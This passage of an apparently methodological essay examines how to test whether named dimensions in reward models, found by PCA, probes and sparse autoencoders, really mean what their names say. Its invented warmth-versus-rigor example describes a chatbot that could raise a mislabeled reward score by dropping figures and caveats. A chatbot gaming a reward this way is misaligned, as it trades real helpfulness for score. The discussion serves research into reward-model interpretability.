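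Selecting a head on some pairs and testing it on others would solve another part of the problem. A researcher could choose the best humor head on 42 pairs and report its accuracy on the other 42. A head that had only been lucky would fall to about 50%. This would also show whether the same head stays the best. On Llama3-8B-RM, heads 7 and 37 tied on humor with 80 correct pairs each, so one pair would have decided which was selected.

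However, held-out pairs from RPR wouldn't show whether head 9 tracks humor or informality. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and held-out pairs, and if its funny answers are always informal, a head that tracks informality will score well on both sets. Distinguishing humor from informality requires pairs in which the funnier answer is more formal, such as a deadpan reply paired with a cheerful one without jokes.

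### What random heads can do

In their random-head comparison, Luo and colleagues replaced the principal components in their full method with directions made of random numbers and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The full method sets the weights using five labeled pairs from each RPR category. The table gives the average accuracy over the five RPR categories. "Uniform" and "Gaussian" are the distributions from which they drew the random numbers.

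| Source of embeddings | Single trained head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | Decomposed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it (a chatbot) | 0.746 | 0.630 | not reported | 0.796 |

On Gemma-2B-RM, the decomposed heads improve on the single head by 0.186, and uniform random heads improve on it by 0.134, about 72% as much. On humor alone, the random heads score 0.907, compared with 0.690 for the single head and 0.975 for the decomposed heads.

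Random heads can do this well largely because of the five labeled pairs. Heads that agree with the pairs get more weight, so the combined head leans toward the average difference between the pairs' right and wrong answers, whatever the individual heads are like. The single head receives no such information about the category. An ensemble of trained heads did receive it and still reached only 0.721 on Gemma-2B-RM, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among its heads.

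The figure of 72% is not stable, though. Gaussian random heads provide only 31% of the gain on Gemma-2B-RM. On Llama3-8B-RM the order is reversed: Gaussian heads provide 36% of the gain, and uniform heads do worse than the single head. This is odd, because Luo and colleagues rescaled all the random heads to the same length. A rescaled list of 2,048 random numbers should point in a practically random direction under either distribution, as long as the numbers are centered on zero. Either the uniform numbers were not centered, or the result depends heavily on which 100 heads were drawn. The reported standard deviations don't show which explanation is right, because they measure how accuracy varied over 20 samples of the five pairs.

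The results for the chatbot's embeddings favor PCA most. There the decomposed heads beat random heads by 0.166, and random heads fell well below the single trained head. The improvement is 26% over random heads and about 7% over the single head, although Luo and colleagues describe the 26% as the improvement over the single head. Random directions may do better in reward models because those models were trained on preferences, but the three models also differ in size and design.

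Results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, are similar. With 15 labeled pairs per category, random heads provide about two thirds of the gain on Gemma-2B-RM. On Llama3-8B-RM, they do slightly worse than the single head, which comes within 0.014 of the decomposed heads. On safety questions, uniform random heads score slightly higher than decomposed heads with both reward models.

Overall, personalized reward models work better when built from principal components than from random directions. But the random heads show that a combination can be accurate even if none of its parts has a meaning. The adaptation results therefore support Luo and colleagues' claim about prediction, but provide little evidence about whether the dimensions' names are right.

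The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand to identify its preference attribute, because there were thousands, and that they did not work with psychologists. They could have made a small start by reading the three humor pairs that head 9 got wrong. They suggest that future work could look for patterns in the first 100 heads and check whether the last 100 are mostly noise. They also warn that the method does not control what a head means, so a head could capture a harmful preference.

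### Probing a reward model

Researchers can also use labels to test whether a reward model's embeddings contain information about a chosen quality. They freeze the model, pass labeled answers through it, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the embeddings. *Probing Preference Representations* built a benchmark called MRMBench from six such tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its easy version has two labels per task, such as "succinct" and "verbose", and its hard version has three. Each probe is a single linear layer, trained on about 9,800 to 14,700 answers and tested on about 1,000.

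High accuracies can mislead here because some labels are much more common than others. In the complexity task, 87% of the training answers count as "basic", so a probe could do well by always giving that label. Two reward models built on different language models, Gemma 2B and OpenLLaMA 3B, score within 0.2 points of each other on all six easy tasks (about 54.5, 71.7, 74.5, 72.6, 91.0 and 82.2%), most likely because both probes always chose the same label within each task. Even the model with the highest average, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, clearly beats these scores only on harmlessness, with 87.5%. It is three points better on helpfulness, one point better on correctness and no better on the other three.

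In the hard version, the Gemma-based reward model scores 21.5% on coherence. Always answering "coherent" would probably score about 72%, because the top label covers the same answers in both versions. When a probe scores lower than a constant answer, the result reflects the probe's training more than it reflects the reward model.

*Probing Preference Representations* also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. The researchers trained ten reward models, using two language models and five amounts of preference data, and used each to train the same chatbot. For every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and how often the trained chatbot beat the original on that dimension was above 0.8. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench's average score, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that ask reward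 models to choose between answers.

With only ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. The models also differed only in size and amount of training data, which could improve every probe and every chatbot at once. Linking the verbosity probe to verbosity in particular would require showing that it predicts wins on verbosity better than the harmlessness probe does. The verbosity probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the reward model likes long-winded answers, only that they can be identified from the embeddings. In the chatbot comparison, the more concise answer won.

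### Readable but unused

A reward model can contain information that has no effect on its score. The score is the dot product of the embedding and the learned weights w, while a linear probe measures the same embedding along its own direction v. Moving the embedding by tv changes the score by t(w·v), which is zero when v is at right angles to w. For example, if the first number in an embedding is length, the second is accuracy, and the weights are (0, 1), a probe can recover the length perfectly, but length doesn't affect the score.

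One should also expect near-right angles by default, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Anyone who has trained a probe on the last layer can calculate w·v, which is a better guide to the score than the probe's accuracy. This calculation still isn't a full causal test, because changing the length of a real answer also moves its embedding in other directions.

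Language models represent many properties of text before anyone trains them to score answers. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which MRMBench lists as a baseline without preference training, average 75.2% on the easy tasks. Probes on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model from the same family, average 79.6%. So most of what the probes can detect was probably there before the reward model learned any preferences. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

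A probe can also learn the task with little help from the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

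Researchers could build a control task for a reward model by giving each question a random label that all its answers share, then splitting those answers between training and testing. A probe that did well on this task would be recognizing questions rather than judging answers. *Probing Preference Representations* reports no control task. For verbosity, another useful comparison would be a probe given only the word count.

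The same work proposes inference-time probing to identify the dimensions that a reward model relies on for a particular answer. The method groups labeled embeddings into clusters for each dimension and measures how far the answer's embedding is from the cluster centers. An answer to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lies close to the harmlessness centers, so the researchers infer that its score depends on harmlessness. But the distance doesn't depend on the weights w, so it would be the same for a reward model that gave harmlessness no weight.

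The distances do help with filtering training data. When the researchers discarded training samples that were far from every center, the resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% when they discarded none and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. A large distance therefore seems to be a sign that a score is unreliable, perhaps because the answer is unlike the labeled ones.

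## How can human judges test a dimension?

Benchmark labels show how well a dimension sorts answers that someone has already classified. Human judges can examine the dimension more directly by looking for an intruder among its examples, naming the dimension without knowing what others have called it, predicting its value on new answers, or rating answers on the named quality without being told about the dimension. Each protocol gives the judges different information, so each can refute a different claim.

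### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, which find themes in large collections of documents. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and like a latent preference dimension, it has no label until someone interprets it. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth was an intruder, improbable in that topic but probable in another. For example, most people easily pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If a topic's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. Eight people recruited online judged each set, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder.

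Chang and colleagues tried this on three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, using articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. They also measured how well each model predicted the words of documents it had not seen. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted best, but its topics made the least sense to the human judges. Its advantage in prediction could be small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each word of a new document about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model whose topics usually made the most sense to the judges.

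A researcher could adapt the test to a preference dimension by showing judges six pairs of answers, where the two answers in each pair differ strongly on that dimension. The answer with the higher value is on the left in five pairs and on the right in the other. The judges try to find this reversed pair, the intruder. They can't identify it by its subject matter, because it is an ordinary pair whose answers the researcher has swapped.

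If eight judges guess, there is about a 3% chance that at least four of them find the intruder, so one of 32 meaningless dimensions would be likely to pass. Requiring five correct judges lowers the chance to about 0.5% per dimension. These figures assume that the judges' guesses are independent, but people often make the same mistake. One topic in Chang and colleagues' study consisted mainly of political words but also included "taxis", which seven of eight judges took for the intruder. Showing the same six words to more people would not have helped, so it is better to use several sets of words for each dimension.

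A badly chosen intruder can also lower the score. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the correlated topic model's scores, because some intruders could have come from topics closely related to the one being tested.

If people repeatedly fail to find the intruder, they probably can't see what the dimension's examples have in common. Finding it isn't evidence for any particular name, because they never see one. For example, people could easily find the intruder for the invented "warmth" dimension by looking at exclamation marks, which are what it really tracks.

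Chang and colleagues used a second task to test whether topics fit individual documents. People read a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. The model had given three of the topics the most weight in that document and the fourth little weight, and people had to find the fourth. A version for preference dimensions would show people a pair of answers and the names of four features, three active for the pair and one inactive, and ask them to find the inactive one. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time. Unlike the test with reversed pairs, this one depends on the names, so a wrong name would lower the score.

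### Naming, predicting and rating

In blind naming, several people look at the same pairs separately and write down what distinguishes the answers on the left from those on the right. They don't see one another's names or the one the researcher or a language model has already chosen. Other people then judge which names mean the same thing. If the published name is "warmth" but the namers write "friendly", "informal", "short" and "enthusiastic", then "warmth" is only one of several readings. If even one namer writes "exclamation marks", the researcher can count the marks in all the examples and check whether their number explains the dimension better than "warmth" does.

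People can find a theme in almost any handful of texts, so the researcher should also have them name some sets of randomly chosen pairs. Agreement on the dimension's name means little unless it is clearly higher than agreement on names for the random sets. Even a name that everyone agrees on can be wrong, because the namers may all share the same association. For example, ten people could independently write "friendly" for a dimension that actually tracks exclamation marks.

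In a prediction test, judges read the dimension's name, look at new pairs of answers and say which answer in each pair has the higher value. This is the human version of the fidelity check that Movva and colleagues run with a language model. If the name is wrong or too vague, the judges will be right only about half the time. The choice of pairs matters as much as their number, because a sample without cases like the reply to a bereaved user would make the name "warmth" seem more accurate than it is.

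If judges who are given a dimension's name predict the dimension's values poorly, the name doesn't fit, but another might. To find out, the researcher can give a second group of judges examples of the dimension without the name. If this group predicts the values better than the first, the name leaves out something that people can see. If neither group does better than guessing, the dimension probably has no meaning that people can readily grasp.

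In direct rating, the judges know nothing about the dimension. They read a definition of warmth and rate how warm each answer is, say from 1 to 7. The researcher then correlates their ratings with the dimension's values. This is the most direct test of convergent validity, because neither the dimension's name nor the chosen examples can bias the judges toward its values.

The size of the correlation depends on how consistent the raters are. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.4. Even a perfect measure of what they both perceive as warmth would then correlate with one rater's scores at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Averaging several raters raises this ceiling. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

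reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With five raters, the reliability of the ratings is 0.77, which raises the highest correlation the dimension could have with them to 0.88. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be excellent with one rater, but with five it would leave much of the reliable variation in the ratings unexplained.

### A precedent from the study of vision

Cognitive scientists have already run several of these tests on dimensions learned from people's choices. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied how people perceive everyday objects. Participants saw images of three objects and picked the odd one out, without being told what to base their choice on. The final model used 1.46 million of these choices, up from more than 800,000 in an earlier paper on the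 project (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). The images showed 1,854 objects, which can form more than a billion sets of three, so participants saw at most about 0.14% of those sets.

The model gives each object a value on each dimension. To calculate how similar two objects are, it multiplies their values on each dimension and adds up the products. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of objects i and j, the rule for three objects is

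P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)).

In an invented example with two dimensions, "animal" and "dangerous", a wolf has the values (1.5, 1.0), a poodle (1.5, 0) and a knife (0, 1.2). The similarity is 2.25 for the wolf and the poodle, 1.2 for the wolf and the knife, and 0 for the poodle and the knife. The model predicts that 69% of people will pick the knife as the odd one out, 24% the poodle and 7% the wolf. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it turns differences between scores into choice probabilities, but its scores measure similarity rather than quality.

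The values can't be negative, and training favors zeros. Rotating the axes would usually produce negative values and fewer zeros, so researchers can expect repeated training to find similar dimensions, and they can check whether it does. Hebart and colleagues found 49 dimensions, which they describe as highly reproducible. Repeating PCA on the same data wouldn't be a useful test, because it returns the same components every time, whether or not they mean anything. A researcher would have to run PCA on different samples of comparisons.

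Participants also suggested names for the dimensions and rated objects on them. Hebart and colleagues report that people can rate objects accurately, and that the ratings can be used to estimate how similar two objects will seem. Estimating similarity from the ratings is especially useful because it shows whether the part of a dimension that people can recognize also explains their choices.

The equivalent test for a reward model would be to have people rate answers on every named quality, and then to predict annotators' choices from the ratings alone. If these predictions were much worse than those made from the dimensions themselves, the names would be missing something that made the dimensions predictive. For example, if the ratings reached an AUC of 0.58, compared with the average of 0.672 that Movva and colleagues report for their features, less than half of the features' improvement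 over guessing (0.5) would remain.

Movva and colleagues did part of this, using a language model as the rater. To compare preferences across datasets, they had GPT-5-mini judge which answer expressed a described feature more strongly in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. They then used these judgements, instead of the autoencoder's values, to estimate the feature's effect on win rates. Their finding that Chatbot Arena users like an informal style and PRISM annotators dislike it is therefore about informal style as GPT-5-mini judged it from the description.

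Odd-one-out choices could also provide an independent set of dimensions for comparison. If people picked the odd one out among three chatbot answers, a model could learn which differences they notice, and researchers could check whether PCA or a sparse autoencoder finds the same ones. This may not work as well as it does for objects. Riesenhuber (2020) points out in *How the mind sees the world* that Hebart and colleagues studied only concrete concepts, though he thinks the method could conceivably be extended to abstract ones. Reading three long answers also takes far more time than looking at three pictures.

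Such dimensions would still show what people notice rather than what they want. *Core dimensions of human material perception* describes a similar study with 600 photographs of 200 kinds of material. The researchers derived 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", from over 1.8 million judgements. People evidently notice whether a material is green, but that doesn't mean they prefer green materials.

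### What annotators wrote and what researchers thought

Movva and colleagues used two checks that involve people to test their own features. The first used part of the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators saw four answers, chose the best and explained their choice in writing. The sparse autoencoder had no access to these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 read the explanation and the descriptions of the four features active for that pair, then decided whether the annotator had mentioned any of them. It found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when Movva and colleagues replaced the active features with four random inactive ones.

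These percentages refer to four features at a time, so the rate for a single feature is lower. If each feature has the same chance p of matching and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which makes p about 21% for active features and 10% for inactive ones. An active feature is about twice as likely to match as an inactive one, but roughly four out of five active features don't match the explanation. Some of these may be good features that the annotator didn't mention, since many explanations are short.

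Some matches are easy to get because the descriptions are broad. One annotator wrote that an answer gave "helpful and practical tips" for booking a flight, and GPT-5 matched this to a feature about concrete, practical suggestions. Many explanations probably praise an answer in similar terms. Other matches are more specific. For example, one annotator preferred a list because it made a bicycle route easier to follow. The number of matches per feature ranged from 32 to 866 out of 5,000.

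Movva and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to ignore the direction of the preference, so if an annotator liked an answer's discussion of AI, this counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The check can therefore support the claim that a feature concerns something annotators mention, but it can't confirm the direction of preference estimated by the regression. In one printed example, an annotator praised an answer for recommending a restaurant in Barcelona with sustainable, locally sourced food, although mentions of sustainability strongly lowered win rates in the dataset overall. GPT-5 counted this as a non-match only because it was comparing the annotator's comment with a feature about cultural framing.

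Annotators' explanations might also match active features more often than inactive ones because active features describe how the two answers differ, as does almost anything an annotator might write about them. Someone who had no part in the choice would probably show the same pattern when describing the answers. To test this, a researcher could ask other people to describe the difference between the answers without saying which is better. If 60% of these descriptions also matched, the result would show that the features capture visible differences, but not that annotators chose because of them. Annotators may also be wrong about their own reasons.

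For the second check, Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects in each of five datasets and kept the 47 that still predicted choices when they analyzed each dataset's features together. Three machine learning researchers who had not worked on the study then judged, yes or no, whether each feature was interpretable and whether it was helpful. A feature was interpretable if its description was clear and one could easily tell whether an answer fitted it, and helpful if it improved the researcher's understanding of what people prefer and seemed worth exploring further. At least two of the three researchers rated each of the 47 features interpretable, and at least two rated 41 of the features helpful.

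These ratings concern the wording of the descriptions. The researchers could rate a description without comparing it with the feature's values, so if two features' descriptions had been swapped, both could still have counted as interpretable. GPT-5 was also instructed to write concise, concrete descriptions, which makes clear wording likely whether or not a description is right. Including some false descriptions would have shown whether true ones receive better ratings.

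The helpfulness ratings are better evidence of usefulness, because a clear description can still be uninformative. But the raters were machine learning researchers, not the people whose choices the features describe. A researcher might find a feature helpful for studying votes on Reddit even if the voters wouldn't recognize it as a reason for their votes. Movva and colleagues make only a modest claim for this check, which they call a "sniff test".

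### When a language model can replace the judges

Movva and colleagues use GPT-5-mini to check the descriptions that GPT-5 wrote. This is a cheap way to judge thousands of pairs, but models from the same company may use words such as "practical" or "warm" in similar ways. A description could then pass because both models interpret it the same way, even if people would interpret it differently.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people on a related task, predicting which texts activate a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In the automated version, a language model reads 15 texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. GPT-5-mini then uses the description to predict which of 15 new texts will activate the feature. Three people did both steps themselves for 30 features, making 450 predictions each.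 GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In an example task from Jin and colleagues, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and five of the 15 new texts mention something circular. Two judges who each picked a third of the texts at random would agree on 56% of them on average. The observed agreement is far higher, so GPT-5-mini seems to be a good substitute for a person for features like this one.

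The agreement is weaker for comparisons between features. Jin and colleagues scored each feature by how accurately the judge predicted its activations, and found correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 between GPT-5-mini's scores and those from each person. The average scores for the two types of autoencoder in the study are about 0.92, so most scores may be so close to the maximum that a few different predictions could change the order of the features. A researcher could therefore trust GPT-5-mini to recognize round shapes but should be more careful about using it to decide which of two features has the better description.

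Jin and colleagues also repeated the automated scoring with GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that the results don't depend on which of the two models does the scoring, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with either.

How far the result extends to preference dimensions depends on the quality being judged. Anyone can see whether an answer contains a bulleted list or refuses a request, and a language model will probably do this about as well. Whether an answer is warm or funny depends on how people react to it, so a model's rating is a prediction of their reaction. For such qualities, researchers should compare the model with human raters and the raters with one another. If two people agree on which answer is warmer in only 75% of pairs, a model that agrees with each of them about as often may be an adequate substitute for a human rater.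 Jin and colleagues report how often each person agreed with GPT-5-mini but not how often the three people agreed with one another.

A model is a poor substitute for human judges if it is likely to respond to the same irrelevant features as the dimension. For example, GPT-4 Turbo favored answers with exclamation marks in Zhang and colleagues' test. If a model with this tendency also rated such answers as warmer, it would wrongly confirm the name of a "warmth" dimension that tracks only exclamation marks. More ratings from the same model would only make the wrong result look more certain.

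People can check a language model's judgements by repeating only a sample of them. Movva and colleagues could have had people judge 200 of the explanations with active features and 200 with inactive ones, without telling them which were which. The margin of error for the difference between the two match rates would be about nine percentage points. GPT-5's judgements gave a difference of 27 points, so this sample could easily have shown whether a gap that large was real.

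### Warmth and rigor in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a table for checking both kinds of validity together. The researcher measures at least two qualities with at least two methods and correlates every measure with every other. Measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of a different quality.

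Suppose an algorithm has found two dimensions that researchers name "warmth" and "rigor". People who know nothing about the dimensions rate 500 answers, with one group rating warmth and another rating rigor. The groups are separate because raters who like an answer tend to give it high marks for everything. The numbers in the table are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

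| | "Warmth" dimension | "Rigor" dimension | Rated warmth | Rated rigor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warmth" dimension | (1.00) | | | |
| "Rigor" dimension | −0.50 | (1.00) | | |
| Rated warmth | 0.55 | −0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Rated rigor | −0.62 | 0.70 | −0.15 | (0.75) |

Both dimensions have a reliability of 1.00 because the model gives the same answer the same score every time. Both also pass the convergent test, since the "warmth" dimension correlates with rated warmth at 0.55 and the "rigor" dimension with rated rigor at 0.70. A researcher who had collected only warmth ratings for the first dimension would probably have kept the name "warmth".

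The "warmth" dimension fails the discriminant test because it correlates more strongly with rated rigor (−0.62) than with rated warmth (0.55). The raters saw almost no conflict between the two qualities, as their ratings correlate at only −0.15. If the dimension were related to rigor only through warmth, its correlation with rated rigor would be about 0.55 × −0.15, or −0.08. The dimension therefore reflects something else that goes with a lack of rigor, perhaps a casual style without figures or qualifications. The "rigor" dimension passes because its correlation with rated rigor, 0.70, is stronger than any correlation between a measure of rigor and a measure of warmth.

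This difference would matter to a developer who gave the "warmth" dimension more weight to make a chatbot kinder. The chatbot could learn to leave out figures and caveats, which would raise its score on the dimension without making its answers much warmer.

The result also depends on which answers people rate. If nearly all the warm answers in the sample were casual and nearly all the rigorous ones were cold, even a perfect measure of warmth would have a strong negative correlation with ratings of rigor. The sample therefore needs some answers that are both warm and rigorous and some that are neither, such as a kind explanation of a diagnosis that includes the survival rates and a curt one that leaves them out.

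## What can a qualitative case study establish?

Researchers often support a feature's name with a case study instead of a panel of judges. They pick a feature with a striking effect, read some of the pairs on which it is active, and say what they think influenced the annotators' choices. Reading the pairs can reveal what a regression coefficient can't, for example that an answer ignored the question. How much a case study establishes depends on which pairs the researchers read and whether any pair could have changed their minds.

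### Why the top examples favor the name

Researchers usually read the pairs with the highest values first, because a pattern is easiest to see there. Movva and colleagues, for example, show GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values. Suppose a feature responds strongly to refusals and weakly to other evasive answers. Refusals might make up 90% of the top 5% but only 40% of all the pairs on which the feature is active. Five pairs from the top would all contain refusals 59% of the time, compared with 1% for five pairs drawn from all the active pairs. Someone who read only the top pairs would probably miss the other evasive answers and name the feature "refuses the request".

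GPT-5 is also told that the answers in every pair "differ along a single feature axis" and asked for the one feature that fits all the examples, so it will tend to give a single name even to a feature that mixes several qualities. The fidelity check draws on the whole range and can reveal a bad name, but it can't produce a better one.

Researchers can also select a case study's pairs by their outcome. If they print only pairs in which the annotator made the choice the explanation predicts, readers can't tell how often the explanation fails.

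### Sustainability in Community Alignment

The 34-point penalty for emphasizing sustainability comes from Community Alignment, where it is the fourth-largest effect among 31 features. Movva and colleagues attribute it to sustainability being irrelevant to the user's request, rather than to indifference to the environment, and give three pairs of answers as evidence. In the first, a user wants stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or thrift shopping. In the second, a beginner wants help building a website, and the losing answer starts with hosting companies that use renewable energy. In the third, a user asks what is driving the growth of remote work. The losing answer cites environmental concerns, while the winning one cites well-being and work-life balance.

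The website pair fits the explanation best. The remote work pair fits less well because cutting commuter traffic is a possible reason for working from home, so that annotator may have found the losing answer unconvincing rather than irrelevant.

The answer about sustainability loses in all three pairs, but the 34-point gap implies that such answers win about 33% of the time and their rivals about 67%. The gap is the difference between an answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature and when its rival does. The printed examples include none of the wins. If sustainability was relevant to the question in most of them, as it was for the annotator who praised a restaurant's sustainable ingredients, the wins would support the explanation better than more losses could.

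The dataset's other features provide evidence that doesn't depend on hand-picked pairs. Annotators also disliked cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details (−25 points), and they favored answers that didn't emphasize community ties (+20) or technology (+19). If irrelevance was the problem, we would expect them to penalize many themes that took the place of practical help, and they apparently did.

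But irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, because the size of the effect varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimate an average coefficient of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about 10% of annotators favor answers that emphasize sustainability. Politics could matter because some annotators dislike environmentalism, or because people with different politics ask different questions or disagree about what is relevant. We can't distinguish between these possibilities with only three pairs.

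### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request put an answer at a 31-point disadvantage. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. They report that users almost always chose the less safe answer. But a 31-point disadvantage implies that answers with this feature win about a third of the time across all the pairs where it is active, so "almost always" describes only the pairs with the largest values.

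The name "refuses user's request" also seems to fit the pairs with the highest activations better than the rest. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that checked the dataset found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. If both figures are right, at least 45% of the active pairs contain no explicit refusal. Reading pairs from the middle of the activation range would show what those pairs contain instead.

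Even the top pairs differ in how unsafe they are. In one, users preferred a story about a woman's sexual interest in her dog. In another, they preferred an interview with a plane crash survivor who has evidently eaten the other passengers, which many people would consider harmless dark comedy. A user who chose the interview over a refusal may have wanted a good story rather than unsafe content. A separate feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only one point, which is hard to square with a general taste for such content. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own requests, so votes on toxic requests come from the people who made them and may not represent other users.

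After this case study, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Canceling out the original votes could have raised accuracy only to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the model must have learned to prefer safer answers from the swapped votes.

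The same swaps also changed the chatbot ranking based on Chatbot Arena's votes. Sixteen of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

The experiment shows how these votes affect a reward model but not why users cast them, because the swaps would have the same effect whether users wanted toxic content, disliked being lectured or enjoyed dark fiction.

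The swap also doesn't test whether the feature's name is accurate, because the researchers selected the pairs by the feature's values. To test the name, they could have a language model pick 1,000 pairs using only the description "refuses user's request", and swap those instead. A smaller gain in safety would suggest that the feature contains something the description leaves out, such as whether the request was toxic. Swapping 1,000 random pairs would provide a baseline. Movva and colleagues report neither comparison.

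### Uncertainty in HH-RLHF

In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a predicted win rate 14 points lower. Movva and colleagues think the annotators may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. They warn that a reward model could instead learn to avoid all uncertainty, and note earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

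They print no pairs for this case, but other features in the dataset offer some support. Annotators favored direct advice over clarifying questions (+7 points). They also favored answers with specific details, such as targeted clarifying questions, concrete suggestions and resources (+6), and answers that avoided generic requests to "tell me more" (+4). This suggests that they disliked generic questions rather than all questions. However, asking for clarification instead of giving substantive information raised the win rate by 3 points, which doesn't fit this explanation.

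The feature's description also combines two behaviors, expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. "I'm not certain, but the museum probably closes at six" expresses uncertainty and still helps, while "Why do you want to know?" deflects without expressing uncertainty. If annotators dislike only deflection, a developer who concludes from the description that they dislike uncertainty would be wrong. Reading pairs that include helpful but uncertain answers would show whether annotators dislike uncertainty itself.

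At least one reward model seems to have learned the cruder rule. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post by Logan Riggs, examines a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, using sparse autoencoders that Jannik Brinkmann trained. One feature was active when an answer said "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one such answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the competing answer's score unchanged. In prompts Riggs wrote himself, the model scored "I don't know" lower than a "yo mama" joke. The feature didn't account for the whole difference, and Riggs noticed that punctuation also affected the scores.

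A commenter on the post then counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained "I don't know". Annotators preferred the answer with the phrase in 165 pairs (42%) and rejected it in 230. A rule that always penalized the phrase would therefore get those 165 pairs wrong. A researcher who read only the 230 rejections could easily have missed this.

### Lists of named features

Papers on interpretable reward models often list features, each with a name and a few examples. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* lists ten features from its model, SARM, each with a description written by GPT-4o and three of the texts that activated it.

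Some of the examples fit more than one name. The sentence "This approach promotes code reusability and modularity" appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Very similar offers to answer any other questions illustrate both "Ethical considerations" and "Guidance and support". GPT-4o received only texts that activated the feature, so its names can't show whether the same theme was equally common in texts that didn't. If half the texts in a dataset give advice, examples of advice will appear under almost any feature.

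SARM does make it clear how each feature affects the score, which is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by its weight. A feature with a positive weight raises the score whenever it is active, whatever its name. The researchers also took the feature most associated with the better answers to safety questions, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the better answers to safety questions and hardly changed for all other answers.

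The rise in the safe answers' scores is little evidence that the feature's name is right, because increasing the weight of any active feature with a positive weight raises the score. The scores of unsafe answers to the same questions hardly changed, which is more informative. But a feature that tracks the wording of refusals would give the same result if most of the safe answers were refusals. Testing the feature on refusals of harmless requests would help show whether it tracks wording or safety. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees that SARM's features match human concepts.

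The list in *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), provides even less evidence. They build a reward model from features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, they looked up their top ten features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features with descriptions. They print four descriptions, which they relate to judging whether statements are correct: "Concluding or summarizing statements", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". They omit the other six and print no example texts.

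Liu and colleagues infer from these four descriptions that the language model has an internal mechanism for judging correctness, and that this explains their reward model's accuracy. But truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions often deny a popular myth, so features for negation could separate true from false answers without any judgement of correctness. Pairs in which the true answer is affirmative and the false one is negative would test this. The explanation is also weakened by their finding that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only from 93.6% to 90.7% when they replaced the selected directions with random ones. Most of the reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on selecting these particular features.

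### From illustration to test

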